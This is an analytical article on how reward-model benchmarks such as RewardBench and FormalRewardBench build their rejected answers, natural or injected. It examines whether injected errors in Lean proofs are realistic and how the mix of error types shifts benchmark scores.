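# Do deliberately inserted errors give valid tests of reward models?

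## Reward models and where their test sets get wrong answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt (a question or task) and another model's answer and returns a score, which should be higher for better answers. Developers use reward models mainly to train language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can usually pick the better of two answers. A reward model learns from many such choices to score new answers.

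To build one, developers show people a prompt with two answers and record which answer they choose. They then copy an existing language model and replace its last layers, which normally predict the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the copy until its numbers agree with the recorded choices as well as possible. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers the first is

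exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the probability that people prefer the first is about 0.73, and it is the same for scores of 102 and 101. Only the gap matters, so a score means little unless it is compared with another score for the same prompt. Training minimises log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), where r_chosen is the score of the answer people preferred and r_rejected is the score of the other one. This penalty is about 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

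The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to one prompt, say sixteen, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model. Developers also filter training data by score. Instead of training a special model, they can prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge, which either rates an answer or names the better of two. Lambert and colleagues rank such judges on the same leaderboard as trained scorers, and the term "reward model" covers both.

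If a reward model scores a wrong proof higher than a correct one, RLHF pushes the language model towards wrong proofs, and best-of-N sampling gives the user the wrong proof.

### Testing on preference pairs

The most direct way to compare two reward models is to train a language model with each and see which language model is better, but that takes a full training run per reward model. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026), a test for reward models that score machine-checkable mathematical proofs, cites the expense of those runs as a reason to test on ready-made pairs of answers instead.

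A preference pair is a prompt with a better answer (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). The reward model scores both answers and wins if the chosen answer gets the higher score. Accuracy is the share of pairs it wins. Suppose a reward model gives four pairs these scores, chosen answer first: 3.1 and 1.4; 0.2 and −0.5; −1.0 and 0.6; 2.2 and 2.1. It wins every pair except the third, so its accuracy is 75%. The narrow win in the fourth pair counts as much as the wide one in the first. A judge that receives both answers at once wins by naming the chosen one. Random guessing would win half the time, so chance level is 50%.

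Accuracy is calculated the same way for any set of pairs, and the result can only be as informative as the pairs are. Before 2024, developers mostly used human choices left over from earlier RLHF projects. People often disagree in such data, and Lambert and colleagues estimated that this limits accuracy to 60 to 70%. They released their test, RewardBench, in March 2024 with just under 3,000 pairs, selected so that one answer was better for a reason someone could check. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, but the original is still useful for studying where rejected answers come from, because it includes them from nearly every source in use.

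### Where the rejected answers come from

Some rejected answers contain natural errors, which a model made while trying to do the task properly. The rejected answers in RewardBench's 447 mathematics pairs are of this kind. They come from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to mathematics questions. RewardBench uses only problems that the model, a variant of GPT-4, got wrong, and pairs each wrong solution with the reference solution. The two answers differ in more than correctness, since one is a reference text and the other is a model's output. A reward model might learn to tell them apart by a surface cue, such as length, format or author's style, without checking the mathematics. Lambert and colleagues name format as a possible source of bias in their reasoning pairs.

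The difficulty with natural errors in ordinary chat is knowing which answer is right. For one group of 40 pairs, the builders paired answers that GPT-4 graded 9 out of 10 with answers it graded between 2 and 5, then checked the pairs by hand. In one pair that they print as an accepted example, the question is how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a short paragraph. The chosen answer gives 2, 2 and 1, and the rejected answer gives 1, 2 and 1. "Amazon" appears seven times and "river" at least five, so both answers are wrong, and the label shows at best that one is slightly less wrong. One bad pair does not discredit the group, but this one passed a manual check even though anyone can verify the answers by counting.

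To make an edited error, someone alters a correct answer, often in one place. The programming pairs in RewardBench were made this way. They come from *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which started from HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with automatic tests. *OctoPack* added one bug by hand to each correct solution in six programming languages, 984 bugs in all. In the first problem, the program must check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The correct program takes the absolute value of each difference, and the altered one omits that step. For the list 1, 2, 3 and a threshold of 0.5, the answer should be no, but the altered program computes 1 − 2 = −1, which is below 0.5, and reports a close pair. RewardBench uses the correct program as the chosen answer and the altered one, which is otherwise identical, as the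 rejected answer.

A prompted error comes from a model told to answer wrongly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs for testing language models as judges, all of which are included in RewardBench. For one group of pairs, they told GPT-4 to write responses that looked correct but didn't really help. Given the request "Make up a nickname for me", it offered "Nickname"; the chosen answer asks the user for an interesting fact to base one on. Most of the time, GPT-4 either answered correctly despite the instruction or failed so obviously that no judge would be fooled. For example, when asked why 4/16 equals 1/4, it wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. Only 47 pairs of this kind made it into the set. Malik and colleagues use the same method in part of *RewardBench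 2*, adding an instruction that tells models to make subtle factual errors.

Edited and prompted errors are both injected errors: somebody put the mistake into the test on purpose.

In the remaining method, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction, found or generated a similar one, and used a good answer to the second as the rejected answer to the first. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The chosen answer is 96, and the rejected answer is a longer, correct explanation that the area of a cube with side s is 6s². Another instruction asks about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", and its rejected answer is a sound explanation of "bigger fish to fry". These rejected answers need not contain any false statements. They are wrong only as replies to the prompts they are paired with, and the researchers created that mismatch as deliberately as they would insert a bug. The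 cube pair also involved a natural error. The small model that wrote the short answer gave 144, and the researchers corrected it to 96 so that it could be the chosen answer.

Leaving aside RewardBench's 740 safety pairs, which turn on whether a model should refuse a request, the counts by origin are as follows.

| Origin of the rejected answer | Where RewardBench got the pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
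| Natural errors and weaker answers | Model answers to mathematics and chat prompts, some pairs revised by researchers | 942 |
| Edited errors | Programs with one bug added by hand, six languages | 984 |
| Prompted errors | GPT-4 under instruction to be unhelpful | 47 |
| Answers to a different task | Similar instructions, found or generated | 226 |
| Made by hand in the style of the LLMBar trick pairs | Researchers | 46 |

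Hand-made bugs are the largest group, at 44% of these 2,245 pairs, and they cover only 164 distinct problems, each in six languages.

### Why builders make the errors themselves

The reason builders stress most for inserting errors is that they can be sure which answer is worse. Zeng and colleagues note that people who compared answers in two earlier collections agreed only 66% and 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Experts agreed on 94% of the LLMBar pairs. Part of that gain comes from careful selection, because LLMBar also includes 100 pairs from existing collections, which the researchers filtered and repaired until one answer was plainly better. Labels are easier to settle for programs. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote each bug so that the program still runs but fails at least one automatic test.

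The same tests would label a model's own failed programs just as reliably, so where a mechanical check exists, reliable labels are not in themselves a reason to insert errors. The advantage of inserting them there is quantity. In 2023 GPT-4 solved 86.6% of the Python problems in HumanEval at one attempt each, which leaves 22 failures out of 164, presumably concentrated on the harder problems. A builder who wanted natural errors from that model would have to sample many more attempts or find more problems, and the shortage grows as models improve. Editing produces a wrong program for every problem, including the easy ones. It also lets the builder choose the type of error, so a mistake that models make once in a thousand answers can appear in fifty pairs. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the bugs as similar as possible across the six languages so that scores in Rust and Python would be comparable,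 which they could not have done with collected bugs.

When answers can't be checked mechanically, as with most chat answers, inserting an error helps the test builder label an answer but doesn't guarantee that the label is right. A builder who alters a correct answer knows what changed, but one who prompts a model to fail still has to read the result, because the model may have answered correctly.

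Whoever inserts an error also knows where it is. In many of RewardBench's programming pairs, the two programs differ by only one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so their length, layout and style are nearly the same. If a reward model scores the correct program higher much more often than chance, it must be responding to the altered spot, and a tester can inspect that spot when the model scores the incorrect program higher. Results on the mathematics pairs are harder to interpret because each pair compares a reference text with a model's output.

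Injecting errors takes less work than sampling many models, grading everything they write and paying several people to settle each comparison. It can still take effort: people wrote the 984 bugs by hand, and Zeng and colleagues inspected every pair. Much less work is needed when a strong language model writes the errors and a program checks them, which helps to explain why the method has spread.

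Muennighoff and colleagues wrote their bugs to find out whether language models could repair code, and the RewardBench team reused them to test reward models. Zeng and colleagues wanted trick answers that would mislead a judge. Neither purpose required the errors to be typical. Ulusan and colleagues do claim that their injected errors are realistic, but that claim needs evidence. In use, a reward model scores whatever its language model writes, and the mistakes in that writing have their own failure distribution, meaning how often each type of error occurs. A programmer inserting a bug into a short function may well leave out "abs", while a language model writing the same function may rarely forget it and more often misread the problem.

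For tests of this kind, we need to find out whether injected errors match the failure distribution, in their types and in how often each type occurs, and whether a mismatch changes the score. It may not, since a reward model that catches every type of error equally often would get the same accuracy on any mixture of them. The importance of a mismatch also depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing between two reward models only needs the better one to score higher, which might still happen on a test full of unusual errors. Someone who wants to know how often a reward model will let a wrong answer through needs the percentage itself to carry over to actual use, which requires the injected errors to match real ones much more closely.

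## FormalRewardBench: five ways of making a wrong proof

Ulusan and colleagues released FormalRewardBench in May 2026. Each of its 250 preference pairs has a correct proof of a competition problem and a wrong answer to the same problem. The wrong answers are of five types, with 50 of each. The preprint includes the prompts behind all five types and an accuracy for each, so readers can check the claim that the errors are realistic more closely than they can with most benchmarks.

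The proofs are in Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A line of code states the theorem, for example that n + m = m + n for any natural numbers n and m. The proof is usually a list of commands called tactics. Each tactic either proves a goal, which is a statement that still needs proof, or turns it into simpler goals. The tactic `rw` rewrites part of a goal using a known equation, and `linarith` tries to prove a goal by linear arithmetic. Proofs can also cite existing theorems by name from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. When no goals remain, Lean's type checker examines the result. Lean treats every statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so a proof that uses the wrong fact fails much as a program fails when it passes a word to a function that expects a number, often with the message "type mismatch".

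Although Lean can already check proofs, Ulusan and colleagues see a use for reward models in training provers, the language models that write formal proofs. A prover usually gets a reward only when Lean accepts the whole proof. An attempt that fails at the last step gets the same zero as a hopeless one, so the prover learns nothing from problems it never solves. A reward model could give partial credit. Lean itself provides some of this information. According to *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), it reports errors tactic by tactic, and any tactic without an error is a sound step even if the whole proof fails. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead want to use reward models to rank candidate steps before using computing time to check them.

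FormalRewardBench tests only whether a reward model prefers a proof that passes to an answer that doesn't. That suits ranking candidate proofs before checking them. But no pair compares two failed proofs, one much closer to passing than the other. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that a reward model can give partial credit, the use that motivated the benchmark.

### Construction and filters

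The problems come from MiniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems stated in Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, an open-source prover, supplied the correct proofs. The benchmark therefore covers only problems that this prover solved, whereas a prover's own failures occur mostly on problems it can't solve.

Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, helped make all five types of wrong proof, producing three candidates of each type for every theorem. Ulusan and colleagues chose it over a specialised prover because they didn't want the errors to reflect mainly one prover's typical failures. This is sensible for a general test, but it makes the test less realistic, since a reward model that helps to train one prover scores only that prover's attempts.

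Wrong proofs in Lean had to pass three filters. Lean had to be able to parse the proof as code, the type checker had to reject it, and the error could not be superficial. An "unexpected token" message disqualified a proof, but a "type mismatch" did not. Python programs skipped the first two filters because Lean can't read them. Ulusan and colleagues then drew 50 pairs of each type at random from what was left.

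### The five types

For the minimal changes, Claude received a correct proof and one of two prompts. One prompt was to change exactly one theorem name, variable, tactic or operator, ideally by one to three characters. The other was to use the wrong hypothesis. In the printed example, the theorem is that a < c follows from the hypotheses h1 (a < b) and h2 (b < c). The correct proof is `lt_trans h1 h2`, and the altered proof is `lt_trans h2 h1`. The theorem `lt_trans` joins two inequalities only if the first ends with the term that begins the second. In the altered proof, the first ends with c and the second begins with a, so Lean reports a type mismatch. These errors are edited in, much like the hand-made bugs in RewardBench's programming pairs.

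To make proofs with misleading comments, Ulusan and colleagues sampled incorrect proofs by the DeepSeek-Prover and Gödel-Prover families and had Claude add comments, telling it to explain the reasoning without attending to correctness. The errors are therefore natural, and only the comments are artificial. The comments are meant to fool judges that favour detailed explanations. The printed example tries to prove n × 0 = 0. Its first tactic swaps the factors, which turns the goal into 0 × n = 0. Its second cites the theorem that anything times zero is zero, which no longer fits. The comment between them gives the correct theorem, that zero times anything is zero, so it describes a step that the code doesn't take.

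For the Python type, the prompt told Claude to act as a programming assistant and solve the problem in Python, with the Lean theorem as context. The printed example "proves" 2 + 2 = 4 by testing whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and printing "Verified!". Claude did what the prompt requested, and the program may well compute the right answer. It is wrong only as a reply to someone who wanted a Lean proof. These pairs belong with the swapped-instruction pairs that Zeng and colleagues built for LLMBar. The Lean filters, if applied, would remove every one of the Python pairs.

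For the forced mistakes, Claude received only a theorem and was prompted to write a complete proof containing a typical error. The prompt listed eight kinds of error, including misapplied tactics, wrong hypotheses, missing cases and confusion about the state of the proof after a tactic. In the printed example, the wrong proof of n + 0 = n cites the theorem about 0 + n.

The prompt for the long proofs is to write a long, complex proof with many sophisticated steps, intermediate results and advanced tactics. Surprisingly, it contains no request for an error. Claude's task was to prove the theorem, with an odd instruction about style, so the mistakes in the failed attempts are natural errors, although Ulusan and colleagues present this as one of their injection strategies.

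The printed example of a long proof probably compiles, which would make it a correct proof labelled as wrong. It again concerns n + 0 = n. It proves n + 0 = 0 + n and 0 + n = n, then calls `linarith`. A note in the example says that `linarith` can't close the goal and that citing the second fact directly would. But the goal is a linear equation, which `linarith` is designed to prove, and the second fact is about 0 + n, not n + 0. The example is far simpler than a competition problem, so it may be an illustration and not one of the 50 pairs.

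The type checker would catch such a case if the long proofs went through it, but the preprint is unclear on whether they did. It applies the Lean filters to types "S1–S4". In the main text's numbering, that range includes the Python type, which skips the filters, and leaves out the long proofs. In the appendix's numbering, S1 to S4 are exactly the four Lean types, including the long proofs, so the sentence probably uses that numbering. The pairs are public, so anyone with Lean can check by running the 50 long proofs.

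| Type | Writer of the wrong answer | Kind of error | Visible difference from the correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal changes | DeepSeek-Prover, with one edit by Claude | Edited | One small spot |
| Misleading comments | DeepSeek-Prover or Gödel-Prover, with comments by Claude | Natural | Added comments |
| Python | Claude | Answer to a different task | Another programming language |
| Forced mistakes | Claude | Prompted | Another author |
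| Long proofs | Claude | Natural, under an instruction to be elaborate | Another author, greater length |

### The claim of realism

Ulusan and colleagues write that their benchmark "naturally captures realistic LLM failure modes" because it consists of actual model outputs and language models wrote the variants. This argument holds for the comment type, where the errors are the provers' own. It holds only in part for the long proofs, since few people who train a prover would tell it to be as elaborate as possible. It fails for the other types, where Claude was only following the prompt.

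The forced mistakes have some further support, because their list of errors came from real failures. Claude compared correct and incorrect proofs by the two prover families and sorted the mistakes into categories. Misapplied tactics, wrong hypotheses and wrongly instantiated theorems were common. But the preprint reports no count for any category and no human check of Claude's sorting, and it doesn't compare the finished pairs with the failures that inspired them. The prompt lists eight kinds of error without frequencies, so even if every kind is real, their proportions depend on what Claude happened to write.

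*FormalMATH* (2025), which introduced another Lean benchmark, sorted prover errors more carefully. It sampled 100 failed proofs at random from each of several provers, used OpenAI's o4-mini to label the errors, and had human experts correct the labels. The four most common patterns were incomplete proofs, inequalities too complex for the prover, misuse of automated tactics and redundant hypotheses. The list of eight omits complex inequalities and redundant hypotheses.

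A model may also fail to make the mistake it was asked to make. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, built a set of 260,000 broken Lean proofs for training models to repair them, and they describe the methods they abandoned. When they told a model to put an "interesting" error into a correct proof, it kept making the same few superficial changes, even at settings meant to make its output more varied. When they named a well-known pitfall, it often altered something else instead, sometimes the theorem itself, and many of the altered proofs still compiled. Claude Opus 4.5 may follow such instructions better. The filters in FormalRewardBench would also remove any proof that compiled, but they can't detect whether a broken proof contains the requested kind of error.

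In another method that Wang and colleagues kept, they deleted one line of a correct proof, told a model to restore it correctly, and saved the failed attempts. This bears on realism because each failed proof differs from the original in one place, as a proof with an edited error does, but the model was trying to get it right.

The people who designed FormalRewardBench's strategies checked realism directly only by reading 50 pairs, ten of each type. They looked for plausible syntax, non-trivial errors and realistic patterns. They don't report how many pairs passed, and they didn't compare the pairs blind with real failures.

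The filters also remove some realistic errors. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on 50 MiniF2F problems and sorted 23,884 failures by type. The largest group, at 18.1%, was proofs that ended with goals still open. Code that Lean couldn't parse made up 8.0%, and references to names that don't exist made up 5.6%. These last two groups make up about 14% of failures, and Ulusan and colleagues probably exclude most of them, because they rule out basic syntax errors and undefined variables as too obvious.

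That loss is modest, but its size depends on the prover and the subject. Over the two problem sets that Klingner and colleagues used, syntax errors were 23.8% of the failures of Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, whose family supplied some of the proofs for the comment type. They gave every model the same prompt instead of using the one Gödel-Prover's developers designed for it, which may have raised the figure. In software verification, *VeriSoftBench* (2026) attributes 49.3% of 296 failures by Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to unknown names. In mathematical analysis, *MA-ProofBench* (2026) reports that invented Mathlib names and incomplete proofs are the main errors.

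It makes sense to leave out errors that any reader would notice, but an invented theorem name is harder to spot. Lean detects it at once, but a reward model that scores a proof without running Lean has to distinguish real names from plausible invented ones. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, included invented theorems and syntax errors among the artificial flaws in the data for their own Lean reward model.

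Ulusan and colleagues concede that the five strategies miss some kinds of failure, such as a wrong induction scheme or deeper errors of meaning, and that uninspected pairs may contain unintended artefacts.

### Accuracy by type

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each of seven reward models, shown both proofs together, chose the correct one in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are general-purpose commercial models. Selene, CompassJudger and RISE-Judge are open models that their developers trained to judge answers, and the models in the last two rows are provers. The mean of the five types is calculated from the published figures.

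| Model | Minimal changes | Comments | Python | Forced mistakes | Long proofs | Mean of the five | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 52 | 72 | 50 | 60 | 56.0 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26 | 40 | 38 | 46 | 36 | 37.2 | 39.7 |
| Selene-1-70B | 44 | 44 | 96 | 18 | 20 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28 | 34 | 100 | 12 | 2 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 16 | 40 | 96 | 8 | 0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
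| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 8 | 28 | 46 | 18 | 22 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 16 | 24 | 48 | 20 | 10 | 23.6 | 9.4 |

The preprint numbers the types differently in its main text and appendix, so the names are the better guide when comparing this table with the appendix. Long proofs are S5 in the main text but S1 in the appendix, where S5 means Python. Minimal changes go from S1 to S2 and comments from S2 to S3. Only forced mistakes have the same number, S4, in both.

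The judge models' results vary widely between types of wrong proof. CompassJudger-14B wins all 50 Python pairs but only one of the 50 long-proof pairs. Those Python pairs are more than half of its 88 wins, and they require only noticing that the answer is in the wrong language. How much such a type affects the overall score depends on how many pairs of it the builders include.

Ulusan and colleagues write that most of the commercial and judge models reach 94 to 100% on Python, but only five of the seven judge models and none of the commercial models do. Claude Opus 4.5 scores highest among the commercial models at 72%, and the others score 30 to 56%. These larger models may give credit to a program that computes the right answer. The preprint includes neither the judging prompt nor any of the models' replies, so it isn't clear how plainly the task demanded a proof in Lean.

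FormalRewardBench also calls the long proofs and the forced mistakes the hardest types, because even the best model gets only 60% and 50% on them, respectively. By that measure the minimal changes are harder than both, since no model exceeds 46% on them, and the comments, where the best result is 52%, are harder than the long proofs. The order of difficulty depends on the model. GPT-5.2 does best on forced mistakes and worst on minimal changes, while CompassJudger-14B gets more than twice as many minimal-change pairs right as forced-mistake pairs.

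Small differences in the table mean little. With 50 pairs, a reward model whose true accuracy is 50% would score between about 36% and 64% in 95 tests out of 100. Claude Opus 4.5's results on the four Lean types, which range from 46% to 60%, could all come from the same true accuracy. Ulusan and colleagues justify using 50 pairs per type by showing that accuracy stabilizes as pairs are added, but their analysis pools all the types, and accuracy stabilizes at around 250 pairs in total.

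### What else separates the two proofs

In the forced-mistake and long-proof pairs, DeepSeek-Prover wrote the correct proof and Claude wrote the wrong one. The two models may differ in layout, naming or choice of tactics, and these surface cues could help or mislead a reward model. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* points to the same weakness in RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

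The judge models' results suggest that such cues matter here. RISE-Judge-7B is right in both orders on 8% of the forced-mistake pairs and none of the long-proof pairs, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Position bias explains only part of this. A model that always picked the first answer would also score zero, but over all 250 pairs RISE-Judge-7B chose the same answer in both orders 72.4% of the time. It was right both times in 32.0% of pairs, so it chose the wrong answer twice in about 40%. Length is the most likely explanation for the long proofs, and Claude's writing style may contribute in both types.

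Two changes to the design would help. Claude could also write the correct proofs for these pairs, so that both proofs in a pair had the same author. For the comment type, where only the wrong proofs received comments, the benchmark could include the same failed proofs without comments, which Ulusan and colleagues must have had. Comparing the two versions would show how much the comments mislead a judge, and the uncommented proofs would be a small test on natural errors.

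The minimal changes don't have this problem, because the two proofs differ only at the altered spot. On this type, which is the cleanest, no tested model gets even half the pairs right.

Claude Opus 4.5 is both the main source of the errors and the model with the highest overall score. It might recognise its own writing, or it might be good at catching the kind of mistakes it makes. The results by type don't settle this. It wrote all of the long proofs and all of the forced mistakes, but it leads the next best model by 18 points on the long proofs and only 4 on the forced mistakes. It leads by 8 points on the comment type, where the errors are the provers', and ties with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, on the minimal changes. Generating the errors again with another company's model would test this directly, but Ulusan and colleagues don't report doing so.

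### Overall scores that do not follow from the types

Each type has 50 pairs, so the overall accuracy should equal the mean of the five accuracies by type. It does for most of the open models, but the reported overall figure is higher for six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Leaving 16 pairs out of the overall figures but counting them as losses in the figures by type would explain all six differences. Claude Opus 4.5's types add up to 140 wins, which is 56.0% of 250 pairs and 59.8% of 234. The preprint doesn't mention any omitted pairs, but missing or unreadable replies are a likely cause.

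The effect is much larger when the reward model scores each proof separately. Under this method Gemini 2.5 Flash has an overall accuracy of 50.9%, fourth among 26 models. Its accuracies on the five types are 4, 20, 4, 12 and 16%, which average 11.2%, or 28 wins in 250 pairs. Those 28 wins would give 50.9% if only 55 pairs were counted. If the overall figure was calculated that way, Gemini's fourth place is based on about a fifth of the benchmark, and counting every pair would put it near the bottom.

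Omitted pairs can't explain every gap between a model's overall score and its average across the types. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scores 9.4% overall in the two-answer comparison, well below its 23.6% average across the types, and leaving out losses can only raise a score. Gödel-Prover-SFT scores 36.4% overall when it scores proofs separately, but averages 1.2% across the types. That overall figure was probably copied by mistake from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has the same overall score and does average 36.4% across the types. Ulusan and colleagues use the Gödel-Prover-SFT figure as their main example of a model that scores well on separate proofs but does badly in direct comparison, though its results by type are poor in both.

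The accuracies by type are therefore the safer ones to use, though they may count a missing reply as a wrong judgement.

### Newer models

The models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published FormalRewardBench scores for later ones. Models have since become better at writing proofs. Klingner and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could prove 92% of their 50 MiniF2F problems within 32 attempts when it received Lean's error messages after each failure. A model that can prove most of the benchmark's problems may also be better at judging proofs of them, but the provers' low scores in the table are a reason not to assume so.

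The closest later result is in *MathAdv* (August 2026), a test that includes a set of "junk theorems". These Lean statements look like mathematical nonsense but are provable because of technical conventions, such as Lean's default value for the first element of an empty list. Every snippet in the set compiles. When four models had to predict whether each one would, GPT-5.5 was right 58% of the time and the DeepSeek models 4%. The models tended to reject snippets that looked absurd when read as mathematics.

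The snippets are designed to mislead, and models would presumably do better on ordinary proofs. The task also differs from choosing between two proofs. A model biased toward rejecting all Lean code will fail when every snippet compiles, but in a preference pair the bias applies equally to both proofs, so the model can still prefer the right one. The 250 pairs are public, and running a 2026 model on them would take at most 500 comparisons.

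## How the mix of error types sets the score

The mix of error types can change a model's score substantially. With the same win rate on each type, CompassJudger-14B would have scored about 22% instead of 35.2% if FormalRewardBench had contained 10 Python pairs and 60 of each other type.

### Splitting the gap into two terms

Number the error types 1, 2, 3 and so on. For type i, let w_i be its share of the benchmark's pairs and q_i its share of the failure distribution. Let a_i be the reward model's accuracy on injected errors of that type and b_i its accuracy on natural errors of the same type. Then, adding up over all the types,

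benchmark score = Σ w_i a_i

accuracy in use = Σ q_i b_i.

Accuracy in use here means the share of pairs the reward model would win if the wrong answers were natural errors in their real proportions. To see why the two figures differ, subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract Σ q_i a_i, the accuracy on injected errors in realistic proportions. This gives

gap = Σ (w_i − q_i) a_i + Σ q_i (a_i − b_i).

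The first sum, the mix term, is zero if the benchmark has the right proportions of error types or if the reward model catches every type equally well. The second sum, the within-type term, is zero if injected errors of each type are as easy to catch as natural errors of that type.

In an invented benchmark, half of the pairs include a proof that misses a case, and the other half include a proof that cites the wrong theorem. A reward model catches 90% of the injected missing cases and 50% of the injected wrong theorems, so it scores 70%. In use, 80% of errors are missing cases, of which it catches 40%, and 20% are wrong theorems, of which it catches 60%, so its accuracy is 44%. The 26-point gap is the sum of a mix term of −12, from the different shares of each error type, and a within-type term of +38, from the different catch rates. The two terms partly cancel, and with other numbers they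 could cancel completely. A benchmark score that equals the accuracy in use is therefore weak evidence that the injected errors are realistic.

Economists and demographers have long used this arithmetic, for example to ask how much of a wage gap between men and women comes from differences in education and experience. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) calls it the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. It has a known weakness, which is that the same gap can also be split the other way:

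gap = Σ (w_i − q_i) b_i + Σ w_i (a_i − b_i).

In the invented example this gives a mix term of +6 and a within-type term of +20. The total is still 26, but the mix term has changed sign. Missing cases are the easier type when injected and the harder type when natural, so having too few of them lowers the score in the first calculation and raises it in the second. This also happens with real data. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate. Mortality was 3.5 points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for +2.1 points of that gap when women were the reference group and −0.7 when men were, though the second figure was not distinguishable from zero. They advise analysts to always report both splits.

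For a benchmark with injected errors, the first split is usually the only one available. Its mix term needs the accuracies a_i, which the benchmark provides, and the shares q_i, which a tester can estimate by sorting a sample of real failures into types. The second split needs b_i, the accuracy on natural errors, and a tester who has that for every type already has a test on natural errors and hardly needs the injected ones.

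The sizes of the mix and within-type terms also depend on how finely the tester divides the errors. FormalRewardBench treats forced mistakes as one type, though the prompt lists eight kinds of error. If provers mostly choose the wrong hypothesis and Claude mostly misapplied tactics, the gap would appear in the within-type term, even if each kind of injected error were as hard to catch as its natural counterpart. With eight types, the gap would move to the mix term, where reweighting could correct it, but each type would have only about six pairs.

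### How far the mix can move a score

The usual measure of how much two sets of shares differ is the total variation distance, written here as TV:

TV = ½ Σ |w_i − q_i|.

The distance is the fraction of the benchmark's pairs that a builder would have to swap for pairs of other types to match the proportions found in use. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no type in common. In FormalRewardBench, each of five types makes up 20% of the pairs. If Python answers never came up in use and the four Lean types were equally common, at 25% each, the distance would be ½ (0.20 + 4 × 0.05) = 0.20.

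The mix term is at most TV times the range of a, which is the highest accuracy on any type minus the lowest. The benchmark has too much of some types and too little of others. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the total excess equals the total shortfall, and each equals TV. The mix term is then TV times the difference between the reward model's average accuracy on the excess pairs and its average accuracy on the pairs that should replace them. Both averages lie between the lowest and highest accuracy, so they differ by at most the range.

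In the Python example, Selene-1-70B's accuracies range from 18% to 96%, a spread of 78 points, so the mix term is at most 0.20 × 78 = 15.6 points. Its actual value is 12.9. GPT-5.2's accuracies range only from 26% to 46%, so its limit is 4 points, and the actual value is 0.2. A bad mix barely changes the score of a reward model whose accuracies are similar across error types, and a tester can check for this on the benchmark before collecting any natural errors.

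### Reweighting FormalRewardBench

The table shows how five of the tested models score with and without the Python type when the remaining types count equally. The last two columns give each model's lowest and highest accuracy on any type, and no mix of these five types could give a score outside that range.

| Model | All five types | Without Python | Lowest type | Highest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
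| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 46 | 72 |
| Selene-1-70B | 44.4 | 31.5 | 18 | 96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 26 | 46 |
| CompassJudger-14B | 35.2 | 19.0 | 2 | 100 |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 24.4 | 19.0 | 8 | 46 |

With all five error types included, Selene leads GPT-5.2 by 7.2 points. Without the Python pairs, it trails by 5.5. CompassJudger's 10.8-point lead over Gödel-Prover comes entirely from the Python pairs. Without them, the two models tie, and both score below the 25% expected from guessing.

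Selene overtakes GPT-5.2 once Python answers make up more than about 9% of the wrong answers, if the Lean error types split the rest equally. Someone training a prover would probably see a much smaller share of Python answers, because provers write Lean, and a parser would easily catch the exceptions. Someone using a general chatbot that often ignores the requested format might see a larger share. The ranking therefore depends on the use, and the benchmark's equal shares of each error type don't match any particular use.

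The ranking still depends on the mix of error types when Python is excluded. On the Lean types, Selene is better on minimal changes (44% against 26%) and misleading comments (44% against 40%), while GPT-5.2 is better on forced mistakes (46% against 18%) and long proofs (36% against 20%). If minimal changes and misleading comments each made up 40% of errors and the other two types 10% each, Selene would lead again, by 39.0% to 34.6%.

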